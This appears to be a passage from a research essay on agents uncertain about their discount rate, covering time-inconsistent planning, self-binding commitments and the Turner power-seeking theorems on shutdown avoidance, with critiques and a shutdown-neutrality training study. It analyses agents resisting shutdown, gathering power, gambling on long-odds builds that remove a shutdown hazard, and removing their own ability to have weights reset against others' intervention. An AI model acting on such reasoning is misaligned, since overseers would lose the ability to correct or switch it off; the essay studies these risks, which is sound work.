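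Pitis proves that no way of combining the two goals can avoid this if the agent's preferences depend only on its present situation and the combined preferences meet several conditions. The agent must rank uncertain prospects by their expected value. If two prospects are equally good for every goal, they must be equally good for the agent. What the agent wants today for tomorrow must be what it will want tomorrow. The method must also work whatever discount factors the goals have, and every goal must make some difference to the result.

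By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two of these conditions force the agent to use a weighted sum of the goals' values with fixed weights. Suppose two future plans are equally good for work but not for play. Only play affects the agent's choice between them, so delaying both plans by one step must multiply the strength of the agent's preference by play's discount factor, 0.5. If the plans are instead equally good for play but not for work, the delay must multiply it by work's discount factor, 0.9. The agent needs a single discount factor for both cases, so the conditions can all hold only if the goals have equal factors.

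Pitis avoids this problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After every step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. Work and play both start with a weight of 1, and after one day their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent now works, as it planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each goal.

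Applying the same repair to candidate discount factors gives the committed agent. A candidate γ that starts with credence p has weight pγ^t after t steps. In build-or-spend, if the agent starts with 5% credence in 0.999, that candidate's share of the total weight grows to 44% by step 26, which is when the agent should start building.

An agent unsure of its survival follows the best plan without any correction, because updating on having survived gives it the same weights. An agent unsure of its preferences gets no such evidence, so it can keep to the plan only by continuing to use weights that no longer match its beliefs about what it prefers.

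### An agent that averages afresh

If the agent instead returns to its original credences at every step, it is a re-averaging agent, and its plans are generally unstable. Lattimore and Hutter show that its plans stay the same in every environment if and only if, at each step, the weights it puts on the remaining rewards are proportional to the weights it put on those same rewards at the start.

A committed agent meets the condition because the date of a reward fixes the weight the agent gives it. A re-averaging agent's weights depend only on how far away the reward is, and Lattimore and Hutter show that such weights meet the condition only if the discount factor is constant. Averaging two or more different factors never gives a constant factor, so there is always some environment in which a re-averaging agent will abandon its plan.

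Lattimore and Hutter show that in a cash-in-once problem like Hutter's, an agent that looks only two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step for the larger sum, so it never collects anything. They also prove that if an agent's weights change only slightly from step to step, the loss from its changes of plan is small, so rounding errors, for example, cannot cause serious trouble.

In build-or-spend, a re-averaging agent makes the same comparison at every step, between D(0) = 1 and 2 × D(20). It waits whenever D(20) is below a half, which happens when its credence in a discount factor of 0.999 is below 44%. With 5% credence, it plans at step 0 to start building at step 26, and at step 1 it plans to start at step 27. If it does not foresee that it will keep changing its mind, it never builds, and it receives 59.5 units, the same as the spender, instead of the 105.8 it expected.

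This 44% is the same as the now-or-never threshold on the total-weight scale because both calculations multiply each candidate's gain from building by 1−γ. When an agent decides one step at a time on the date-0 scale, waiting one step multiplies the gain by γ, so only 1−γ of it is at stake in that step. When an agent decides once on the total-weight scale, the factor comes from the scale. The re-averaging agent needs about 98.7% credence in patience on that scale.

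*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discount functions in simulation. The agent approximates AIμ, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works, so any odd behaviour comes from discounting or from planning errors. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or follow a six-step route that gives no reward until the last step, which gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the small reward collects 792, and one that always takes the long route collects 33,000.

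With constant discount factors from 0.1 to 1.0, the agent always followed the plan it had made one step earlier. It took the small rewards at factors up to 0.4 and the long route at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it behaved erratically because the planning method could not reliably tell which was better. With hyperbolic discounting, it kept to its plans at ten of the eleven settings of κ. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once and then set off on the long route. It repeated this plan for all 200 steps, so it never set off, and it collected a total reward of 792.

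The value of κ deserves little weight. A larger κ means less patience in Lamont and colleagues' formula, but they report that the agent was short-sighted when κ was below 1.8 and far-sighted when it was above. The simulation does show that endless postponement can happen in a running program as well as on paper, and that this required a fairly exact match between the discount function and the rewards.

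Their third discount function weights a reward at step t by t^(−1.01), where t counts from the start of the agent's life. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, and Lamont and colleagues detected no changes of plan. The agent took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed these with the long route, and finally took only the long route, collecting 15,412 in all. The committed agent in build-or-spend behaves similarly, starting impatiently and ending patiently without departing from its plan. So an agent that shifts from impatient to patient behaviour hasn't necessarily changed its plan.

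### Foreseeing the lapse

A re-averaging agent that knows it will average afresh can plan for this. The usual approach treats the agent at each step as a separate player, or "self", in a game against its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no self would want to deviate from, given what the others will do.

In their example, the agent can take an immediate reward worth 8 by its present weights, or continue to a fork. By the same weights, one branch of the fork is worth 9 and the other 5. At the next step the agent's weights will have changed, and it will choose the branch it now values at 5. An agent that foresees this takes the immediate reward.

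In build-or-spend, an agent with 5% credence in 0.999 would still like to leave building to a later self. How long it will wait depends on when it expects that self to start. Building now instead of d steps later is better when

0.05 × 960 × (1 − 0.999^d) > 0.95 × 7.57 × (1 − 0.9^d)

The left side is the value the delay loses under the patient candidate, and the right side is the value it gains under the impatient one. The gain levels off at about 7.2 units, since almost nothing that happens after the first 50 steps matters under 0.9. The loss keeps growing and exceeds the gain once the delay reaches 163 steps. The agent will therefore accept a delay of up to 162 steps but will build at once if the alternative is a longer delay.

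| Credence in 0.999 | Committed agent starts at | Re-averaging agent that ignores its lapses | Longest delay accepted by one that foresees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Step 0 | Builds at once | None |
| 30% | Step 6 | Never builds | 14 steps |
| 5% | Step 26 | Never builds | 162 steps |
| 1% | Step 42 | Never builds | 1,514 steps |
| 0.1% | Step 64 | Never builds | Any delay, so it never builds |

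Foresight helps an agent with 5% credence a great deal, but it does not determine when the agent starts building. Suppose every self expects the selves at steps 26, 189, 352 and so on to build if nobody has built yet. The self at step 26 builds, because the next self expected to build is 163 steps away. The selves before it wait, because none has to wait more than 162 steps. The same reasoning works for any pattern with 163-step gaps, so the agent may start at any step from 0 to 162. By the first self's weights, these outcomes are worth between 100.3 and 105.8.

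Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but they also find that different equilibria can have different values. In one example, they suggest that the first self should pick the equilibrium it likes best, since it moves first. It is less clear why later selves should follow that equilibrium just because an earlier self preferred it. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the selves would choose an equilibrium surprisingly understudied, and count it as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

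Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose single discount factor changes from step to step. If the factors approach a limit, and the limit isn't one of the exceptional values at which genuinely different policies tie for best, there is an equilibrium that eventually stops changing. However, deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With a constant discount factor, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, which is far faster for large problems.

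The hardness result does not carry over directly, because it concerns agents whose selves differ in patience, whereas the selves of a re-averaging agent all have the same mixture of discount rates. But it does suggest that even a capable agent with inconsistent preferences may not find a sensible compromise by calculation.

### Binding later selves

An agent that foresees its lapses has a reason to prevent them. If it can bind itself at step 0 to start building at step 26, its plan is worth 105.8. Without the binding, the plan could be worth as little as 100.3, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 5.5 units to bind itself. Lattimore and Hutter note more generally that an agent which knows it will become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance.

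A binding is worth much more if the agent can interrupt a build. Suppose a re-averaging agent with 5% credence in 0.999 has somehow completed 10 of the 20 building steps. Going back to spending for a while still looks better to it, because D(10) is about 0.38, which is below a half. It would continue without a break only if at most 7 steps remained. Starting to build at once therefore doesn't help, because later selves that ignore their own lapses would abandon the work and never return to it. The agent gets 59.5 units without a binding and 105.8 with one that covers the start at step 26 and the first 13 building steps. It should be willing to give up as many as 46 units of immediate reward for this binding, which is the reward from 46 steps of spending.

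The commitment also has to hold when the agent's preferences later change. At step 26, if the agent averaged over its possible discount rates again, it would expect to gain 5.5 units by putting off building for another 26 steps, so the penalty for breaking the commitment must be larger than that. A program might ensure this by storing its shifted weights, as in Pitis's repair, and removing its own ability to reset them. Removing that ability would also make it harder for anyone else to reset them.

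So uncertainty about its own patience gives the agent a reason to protect its plans from change, in addition to any reason it has to build. This reason is strongest for an agent that correctly predicts its own behavior. An agent that ignores its lapses expects to start at step 26 anyway, so it sees no need to protect its plan.

Whether the agent ought to bind itself is less clear. Consistency, as Pitis notes, makes the preferences at the first step decisive for all time, which he compares to a present generation stuck with the preferences of its ancestors. An agent that later acquired better evidence about its own goal would want to use it, and a committed agent in the strict sense does not. (If the agent knew in advance what kind of evidence might arrive, it could include a response to each possibility in its original plan.)

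Pitis proposes two compromises. The first, N-step commitment, lets the agent follow a plan for N steps before resetting the weights. In work-and-play, playing once and then working for 30 steps is better than working forever, whatever happens afterwards, so the first self loses little by giving up control of the distant future. In build-or-spend, the length of the commitment matters more. With 5% credence, an agent that resets its weights every 27 steps or more builds at step 26, but one that resets them more often never reaches its starting date.

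The second compromise, "historical discounting", lets the influence of earlier weights fade. At each step, the agent mixes the shifted weights with its original ones, in proportions η and 1−η. With η = 0 it averages with its original weights every time, and with η = 1 it is fully committed. Pitis tries this in a version of work-and-play in which the agent's tastes drift, over the first ten steps, towards playing only occasionally. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps and then every tenth step, which the first self values at 2.635. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, and the value rises to 3.105. With η = 0.98, the value is 3.198, close to the 3.200 of full commitment, and the agent still adopts its new tastes eventually.

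In build-or-spend, the agent builds only if it has a much longer memory. Pitis leaves open which discount factor the combined agent should use when it updates its weights. If it uses the highest candidate, 0.999, and judges at each step by its current weights, an agent that starts with 5% credence in the patient candidate never builds when η = 0.99. The patient candidate's share levels off at 36%, short of the 44% that building requires, because the original weights are partly mixed back in at every step. With η = 0.995, the agent builds at about step 37. The dividing line is near 0.993, so in this example an agent that mixes in even 1% of its original weights at each step behaves like one that is simply impatient.

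## Applying the theorems about power-seeking

Build-or-spend has one reward function, under which building is a good investment. The claim that patient agents gather power is broader, because it covers agents with many different goals. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind. Some hold for every discount factor but need an unusually symmetrical environment. Those that apply to more environments assume complete patience, and an agent with 1% credence in a discount factor of 0.999 is noticeably less patient than that.

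### Measuring POWER

Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. The POWER of a state s at discount factor γ is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for R, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state. The remaining rewards start one step later, so dividing by γ undoes that step of discounting. Multiplying by 1−γ turns their total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

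Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, it picks the one with the highest reward, which is n/(n+1) on average. The POWER of its starting state is therefore 2/3 with two states to choose from and about 0.91 with ten.

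The 1−γ in the formula is the same factor that defines the total-weight scale, so POWER gives the rewards of patient and impatient agents the same total weight. Anyone who averages POWER over the candidate discount rates by credence has therefore adopted that scale, perhaps without noticing.

An agent's patience can affect which states give it the most POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, covers the two extremes. At γ = 0, if the outcome of every action is certain, the agent gains the most POWER by moving to the state with the most possible next states. At γ = 1, the agent cannot expect any action to raise its POWER, because it can already reach anything it could reach afterward. If it can get from any state to any other, every state has the same POWER at γ = 1. Only actions that the agent cannot undo can change its POWER, and on average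 they can only reduce it.

In build-or-spend, this means that building can lower the agent's POWER, even though it doubles the agent's income under the original reward function. Suppose that spending, each building step and the finished state all have random rewards, and that the agent can start building whenever it likes but cannot go back afterwards. At γ = 1, the spending state has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle either there or in the finished state. The finished state has a POWER of only 1/2, because the agent has to stay there. An investment raises POWER only if it lets the agent reach more situations, or reach them sooner when γ is below 1. The calculations below therefore use a choice between shutting down and staying on.

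### Results for every discount factor

The theorems describe what is true for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense. A reward function can be reordered by assigning its rewards to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its possible reorderings support the claim as support its opposite. This is slightly weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because a tie is enough, but it is stricter in that the condition must hold for every possible list of rewards.

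Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every γ from 0 to 1. They apply when one state or action offers a copy of everything that another offers. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can go left or right, and each way leads through an entrance to two further states. The agent can remain in either of the two states on the right, but in only one of those on the left. If we relabel the states, the right offers a copy of everything the left offers, plus something extra.

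The proof swaps the rewards of matching states. If a reward function makes going left better, the swap produces one that makes going right better, so left can't be better under more reorderings of the rewards than right. By Proposition 6.6, a state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions. By Proposition 6.9, the action that keeps more options open tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. These results don't depend on the agent's patience, because the matched courses of events agree step by step and any discounting affects them equally.

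Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy, and shutdown is an example. Suppose an agent can either shut down and remain off forever, or stay on, pass through a corridor for one step, and then settle in one of two rooms. Shutting down gives the same reward from the first step onwards. No plan for staying on does that, because the agent cannot remain in the corridor. The plans for staying on therefore contain no copy of shutting down, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply, even though staying on seems to offer more.

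The conclusion can also fail when the agent is impatient. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0 to the off state, the corridor and the two rooms. With γ = 0.5, shutting down is better in 14 of them and staying on in 10, because an impatient agent loses more from a bad corridor than it gains from a choice of rooms. With γ = 0.999, staying on is better in 16 and shutting down in 8.

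In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of these theorems, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) overlooks this point. He uses the result about copies to derive shutdown avoidance in the left-or-right example at every discount factor. But neither left nor right contains a copy of shutdown, because each begins with an entrance where the agent cannot remain. Turner and colleagues reach their own conclusion about shutdown by a different argument, which requires the agent to be completely patient.

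### Results for complete patience

At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward counts, and a finite corridor has no effect on it. Turner and colleagues therefore compare how often the agent visits each state in the long run. These long-run patterns are much easier to match than whole courses of events.

| Result | Discount factor | What the environment needs | What holds for most reward functions |
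|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | Any | A step-by-step copy of one state's options among another's | The state with more options has at least as much POWER |
| Proposition 6.9 | Any | A step-by-step copy of one action's options among another's | Keeping options open seeks POWER and is optimal |
| Proposition 6.12 | 1 | A copy of one state's long-run patterns among another's | The state with more patterns has at least as much POWER |
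| Theorem 6.13 | 1 | A copy of one set of long-run patterns in another, with no overlap with the rest | Average-optimal policies end up in the larger set |
| Corollary 6.14 | 1 | At least two states in which the agent can remain forever | Average-optimal policies do not end up in any particular one |

The claim that agents avoid being switched off rests on Corollary 6.14. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so a completely patient agent that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends, but a player who survives can reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's score.

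The corollary describes where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot may idle in the middle of a room for a while even if it tends not to stay there permanently. The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Irregular chance events can break the match between two sets of patterns.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if an action leads to strictly more POWER than another for a completely patient agent (γ = 1), it also does for an agent whose γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment, and the proof gives no general figure. The thesis adds that the ranking of all states by POWER stops changing once γ is high enough. Its proof relies on continuity, which does not rule out two states swapping places infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The claim does hold if only finitely many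 reward functions are possible, because each state's POWER is then a ratio of polynomials in γ near 1, and two such ratios can cross only finitely many times.

The continuity result covers only POWER. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether actions that are optimal for most reward functions at γ = 1 are also optimal for most of them when γ is slightly below 1. An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, a route with a POWER of 3/4 leads to three possible end states, and another, with a POWER of 2/3, leads to two of the same three. With random rewards, the route with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour whenever one of the shared end states is best.

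The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources is weaker still, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture it by extrapolating from their results. The case for expecting an unsure agent to gather power depends more on this conjecture than on any of the theorems.

### An agent with several candidates

Turner and colleagues give their agent a single discount factor throughout, so none of their results applies directly to an agent that averages over several. Proposition 6.9 extends easily, because its swap argument requires only that the matched courses of events agree step by step. In an environment without chance events, it therefore holds for a committed agent with any averaged discount function D(t), on either scale. But the proposition already applies to an agent that is sure its discount factor is 0.9, so being unsure adds nothing to the tendency to seek power.

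A patient candidate might matter more for the results about complete patience. The later part of a committed agent's best plan is optimal for its most patient candidate, but that candidate is 0.999 and the theorems apply only at γ = 1. In a finite environment, policies that are optimal for a given reward function at a high enough γ are also average-optimal. The threshold depends on the reward function, and no value below 1 is high enough for all of them. We have to work out particular cases to find out how closely an unsure agent behaves like a completely patient one.

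The simplest case is a now-or-never fork in which the rewards on each branch are constant after the first step. The choice depends only on how the agent divides its total weight between the first step and all later steps. An agent with a single discount factor γ puts a share 1−γ of its weight on the first step, so an averaging agent that puts the same share there makes the same choice.

On the date-0 scale, the first step has a weight of 1. If the agent has 1% credence in a discount factor of 0.999 and 99% in 0.9, the total weight is 19.9. The first step gets 1/19.9 of it, so the agent acts like one with a single γ of about 0.95. With 50% credence in 0.999, the total is 505 and the equivalent factor is about 0.998. On the total-weight scale, the equivalent factor is the credence-weighted average of the candidates, about 0.90 with 1% credence in 0.999 and 0.95 with 50%.

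Now return to the fork between shutting down and staying on, but with n rooms after the corridor and independent random rewards between 0 and 1. Staying on is better when its discounted average reward per step is higher than the off state's reward. Since the off state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the probability of this equals the expected average reward from staying on:

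share of reward functions that favour staying on = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × n/(n+1)

The corridor contributes an average reward of 1/2 with weight 1−γ, and the best of n rooms contributes n/(n+1) with weight γ. For two rooms, the weighted sum is (3+γ)/6, which agrees with an example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. If the corridor has k steps, γ^k replaces γ. For an averaging agent, the share of its total weight that lies beyond the corridor replaces γ.

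| Agent, with ten rooms available | Equivalent γ, one-step corridor | Share favouring staying on, one-step corridor | Share favouring staying on, 20-step corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of 0.9 | 0.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 1% credence in 0.999, total-weight scale | 0.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 1% credence in 0.999, date-0 scale | 0.95 | 89% | 73% |
| 50% credence in 0.999, total-weight scale | 0.95 | 89% | 73% |
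| 50% credence in 0.999, date-0 scale | 0.998 | 91% | 90% |
| Sure of 0.999 | 0.999 | 91% | 90% |
| Completely patient | 1 | 91% | 91% |

With a one-step corridor, the agent's patience hardly matters. An agent sure that its discount rate is 0.9 stays on under 87% of reward functions, and more patience can raise this only to 91%. The number of rooms has a larger effect. With 100 rooms, the agent sure of 0.9 stays on under 94% of reward functions, while with two rooms even a completely patient agent stays on under only 67%.

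Patience matters when the corridor is 20 steps long. An agent certain that its discount factor is 0.9 is nearly indifferent, because almost 90% of its total weight falls on the corridor. Giving 1% credence to 0.999 raises the share from 55% to 73% on the date-0 scale, but by less than half a percentage point on the total-weight scale. The choice of scale therefore matters as much here as in build-or-spend.

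The longer corridor also shows that the equivalent discount factor depends on the length of the delay. The agent with 1% credence on the date-0 scale acts as if γ were 0.95 over one step and about 0.971 over 20 steps, and the figure keeps rising towards 0.999 for longer delays. In build-or-spend, an agent sure of 0.95 would spend, but this agent builds. No single discount factor represents it in every choice, so a theorem about agents with γ above some threshold might apply to it in one choice but not in another.

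A discount rate of 0.999 also isn't always close to complete patience. If the corridor were 1,000 steps long, an agent certain that its rate was 0.999 would stay on for about 65% of reward functions, compared with 91% for a completely patient agent. The kind of reward also matters. In the thesis's two-room version, if every reward is either 0 or 1 and ties are split evenly, the agent chooses to shut down for 10/24 of reward functions (about 42%), however patient it is.

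### Whose goals "most" counts

The 87% in the table is the probability that an outsider would assign to an agent resisting shutdown if they knew nothing about its goal and treated all rewards as equally likely. It is not the chance that a particular agent will resist, because an agent in this model knows its own reward function and either shuts down or does not. The percentage is also separate from the agent's credences, which concern its discount factor rather than how many other goals would favour the same action.

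Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" counts every reordering of an agent's values equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Thorstad objects with the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2. Most reorderings of its values would make it prefer to stay on, but the agent maximises the values it has, so the reorderings matter only if it could easily have had them instead. Similarly, Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have preferred robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, and listing more crimes he might have committed doesn't make it more likely that he would have wanted to commit one.

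The strength of this objection depends on how training produces goals. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The thesis extends the results to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can redirect towards different goals by changing a parameter, and argues that useful training processes are often of this kind. The proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

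Krakovna and Kramár (2023) address training directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if the agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutting down, it is likely to avoid shutting down. This answers part of the objection, because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. But it still needs an assumption about which of the remaining goals the agent learns, and a capable learner might not choose among them as evenly as a counting argument assumes.

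Thorstad thinks capable systems will generalise well. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that the model can recognise what people want, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act when pursuing a goal over many steps. The thesis makes the related point that a system may know what people want and still not do it if its own objective differs from theirs.

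In his other, more fundamental objection to counting, Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, so by the same theorems most reward functions favour going there. In the ten-room fork, a completely patient agent stays out of a single off state under 91% of reward functions. With 100 Dreamland states in its place, the figure falls to 9%.

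If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland, with its many sheep-counting states. If instead a sensible agent would see that those states are much the same, their number shouldn't matter, and it is unclear why the number of states outside shutdown should. The best reply is probably that states outside shutdown differ in ways that tend to matter to an agent's goals. That is plausible, but it requires knowing which goals are likely, and the theorems were meant to work without that knowledge.

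### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power helps with most goals, an agent may not pursue it, and one that does pursue it may stop far short of disaster. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk must show that many agents would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

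For the agents in Turner and colleagues' model, this gap partly closes. Each agent's reward function includes everything it cares about, including its scruples, so it takes power if doing so is optimal. The question then is how many likely reward functions contain strong scruples, which is the dispute about "most" again. The gap between pursuing some power and pursuing catastrophic power remains. An agent that stays on at the fork is seeking POWER, but it doesn't have to interfere with anyone who isn't trying to switch it off.

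Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that a system would try. Thorstad also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow against the argument that preserving options requires taking as many resources as possible. Gallow agrees that capable agents may favour keeping options open but denies that disempowering people would do so, since it might close options off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also notes that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards preserving as many as possible.

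Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis that power is useful for most goals. He works with decision trees that end after finitely many choices and assumes nothing about discounting. His agent maximises the expected value of a utility function over final outcomes. He represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing this function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

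In Tarsney's framework, an agent has power to the extent that it can bring about many different probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to take it, but not certain to, because the extra distributions may not serve its goal. If the larger set extends past the smaller one in every direction, so that the smaller lies strictly inside it, the agent takes that choice with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so.

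Matching options by relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do, gives a weaker result. Tarsney proves only that the random agent is at least as likely to choose the side with more options. In his example, one side offers a single gamble between three outcomes. The other offers the same gamble with the first two outcomes exchanged, plus an additional gamble. The additional gamble makes no difference, because an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second always takes the single gamble, and an agent with the opposite preference always chooses the other side.

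Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but replies that they show agents will make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, and that they also apply to more specific aims, such as survival and gathering information. An agent that survives usually has at least as many options as one that is destroyed, because it can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. An agent that acquires free information can ignore it. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely have this structure, because most require giving something up.

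Tarsney's strongest result applies to a committed agent whatever its credences about its discount factor, provided that its choices end after finitely many steps. Such an agent has a fixed utility for each complete history of rewards, and the result covers any utility function that is not constant. But a history includes when each reward arrives, so building rules out the history in which the agent receives 1 unit from the start. Neither option in build-or-spend makes available all the histories that the other does, so the result does not settle that choice, which depends on the agent's patience. The framework does not cover a re-averaging agent, because Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

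He also proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goal. He thinks that the usefulness of power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent would give up little by taking power, because it could still get almost everything it could have had otherwise, including most of the early rewards that matter under an impatient candidate discount rate. If it had to sacrifice rewards for a period to gain that power, the discount factor would matter again.

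## Allowing for shutdown risk, diminishing returns and limited goals

So far the agent in build-or-spend has faced no danger, valued each extra unit of reward as much as the last, known exactly how much reward a finished build will bring, and had a goal that never ends. These assumptions all favour building, and none is realistic. Relaxing them can make power less worthwhile for a patient agent, or make the agent less likely to have a patient goal. The second effect lowers the credence in 0.999, which merely delays building for a committed agent that can choose when to start.

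### A steady hazard

Suppose people shut the agent down with a known probability h at each step, whatever it does. Every candidate γ then acts like γ(1−h), because the agent collects a reward only if it is still running. If h is 5%, a γ of 0.999 acts like 0.949 and a γ of 0.9 acts like 0.855, so the effective horizons fall from 1,000 steps to about 20 and from 10 steps to about 7.

The hazard leaves the agent's credences alone. In terms of rates, it adds the same amount, −ln(1−h), to every candidate, so at 1% credence 0.999 still outweighs 0.9 from step 44. But the averaged rate now falls towards 0.052 instead of 0.001. Since building pays only for discount factors above 0.966, a hazard of more than about 3.3% per step makes even 0.999 prefer spending. All the candidates then agree, and no credence or scale can make the agent build. (If the agent doesn't know the hazard, the chance that it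 is low restores some patience, as in Sozou's model.)

The obvious reply is that power may remove the hazard. This table gives the values for γ = 0.999.

| Hazard per step | Spending | Building, if the hazard stays | Building, if the finished build ends the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 1% | 91 | 146 | 1,603 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 13.8 | 703 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 238 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.005 | 1.6 |

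At a shutdown hazard of 5% per step, a build that ends the hazard is worth about 36 times as much as spending. It would be worth 18 times as much even if it didn't raise the agent's income. Spending is better only when the hazard exceeds about 27% per step, and at that level the agent has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of surviving the 20 steps.

An impatient agent doesn't reason this way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% hazard, spending is worth 6.9 and ending the hazard is worth 0.9. An agent with both candidates needs a credence in 0.999 of about 0.9% on the date-0 scale, or 47% on the total-weight scale, before it builds. Without any hazard, the thresholds were 0.8% and 44%. So a hazard rules out building if the agent can't influence it, but barely changes the threshold if building removes it.

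Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown support the same conclusion for a completely patient agent. But an agent might find it easier to lower its risk of shutdown by being useful and giving nobody a reason to switch it off than by overpowering people.

But a patient agent would also accept very poor odds. Suppose it faces a 5% hazard and can make one attempt at the build, which people may defeat. The attempt is worth 1,960 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Spending is worth 19.6, so the attempt is better whenever its chance of success is above 1%.

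Developers could try to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. They score an agent's neutrality by the entropy of the lengths it brings about, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely. In gridworlds (small simulated environments made of squares), their agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness at each length. An agent like this would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, which removes one motive for gathering power. It might still build, though, because the training leaves the patient candidate discount rate in place, and in a run that it knows will last 41 steps or more, a patient agent gains more by building than by spending.

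### Diminishing returns

The 1% gamble assumes that twice as much reward is twice as good. For many goals, extra resources matter less the more the agent already has. A standard way to represent this is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of spending adds the same value. It also gives a simple rule for saving.

Suppose the agent has a stock of resources W and spends c_t of it at step t. It maximises D(0) ln c₀ + D(1) ln c₁ + …, and the amounts it spends must add up to W. Under the best plan, the agent can't gain by moving a little spending from one step to another, so D(t)/c_t must be the same at every step. Spending is therefore proportional to D(t), and the share of the stock that the agent spends now is

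c₀/W = D(0) / (D(0) + D(1) + D(2) + …)

The same share is best even if savings earn a return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means the agent doesn't need to save as much, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

An agent sure that its discount factor is 0.9 spends 10% of its stock at each step, and one sure of 0.999 spends 0.1%. An agent with 99% credence in 0.9 and 1% in 0.999 first spends 1/19.9, or 5.0%, on the date-0 scale. On the total-weight scale, the weights add up to one, so it first spends D(0), which is 9.9%. If the uncertain agent is committed, the share it spends falls over time on either scale.

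| Step | Share of remaining stock spent, date-0 scale | Share of remaining stock spent, total-weight scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 0.15% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

If savings earn nothing, the committed agent on the date-0 scale still has 48% of its original stock after 50 steps, compared with 1.5% on the total-weight scale. A re-averaging agent on the date-0 scale spends 5.0% of its remaining stock at every step and has 7.6% of the original left. Whether that agent foresees its changes of plan makes no difference here, because with logarithmic utility the best share to spend now doesn't depend on what fixed share its later selves spend.

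Diminishing returns make the agent save gradually instead of all at once, but they don't stop it from accumulating. If savings earn 1% per step, the committed agent's stock starts to grow at about step 23 on the date-0 scale and step 67 on the total-weight scale. The re-averaging agent's stock keeps shrinking.

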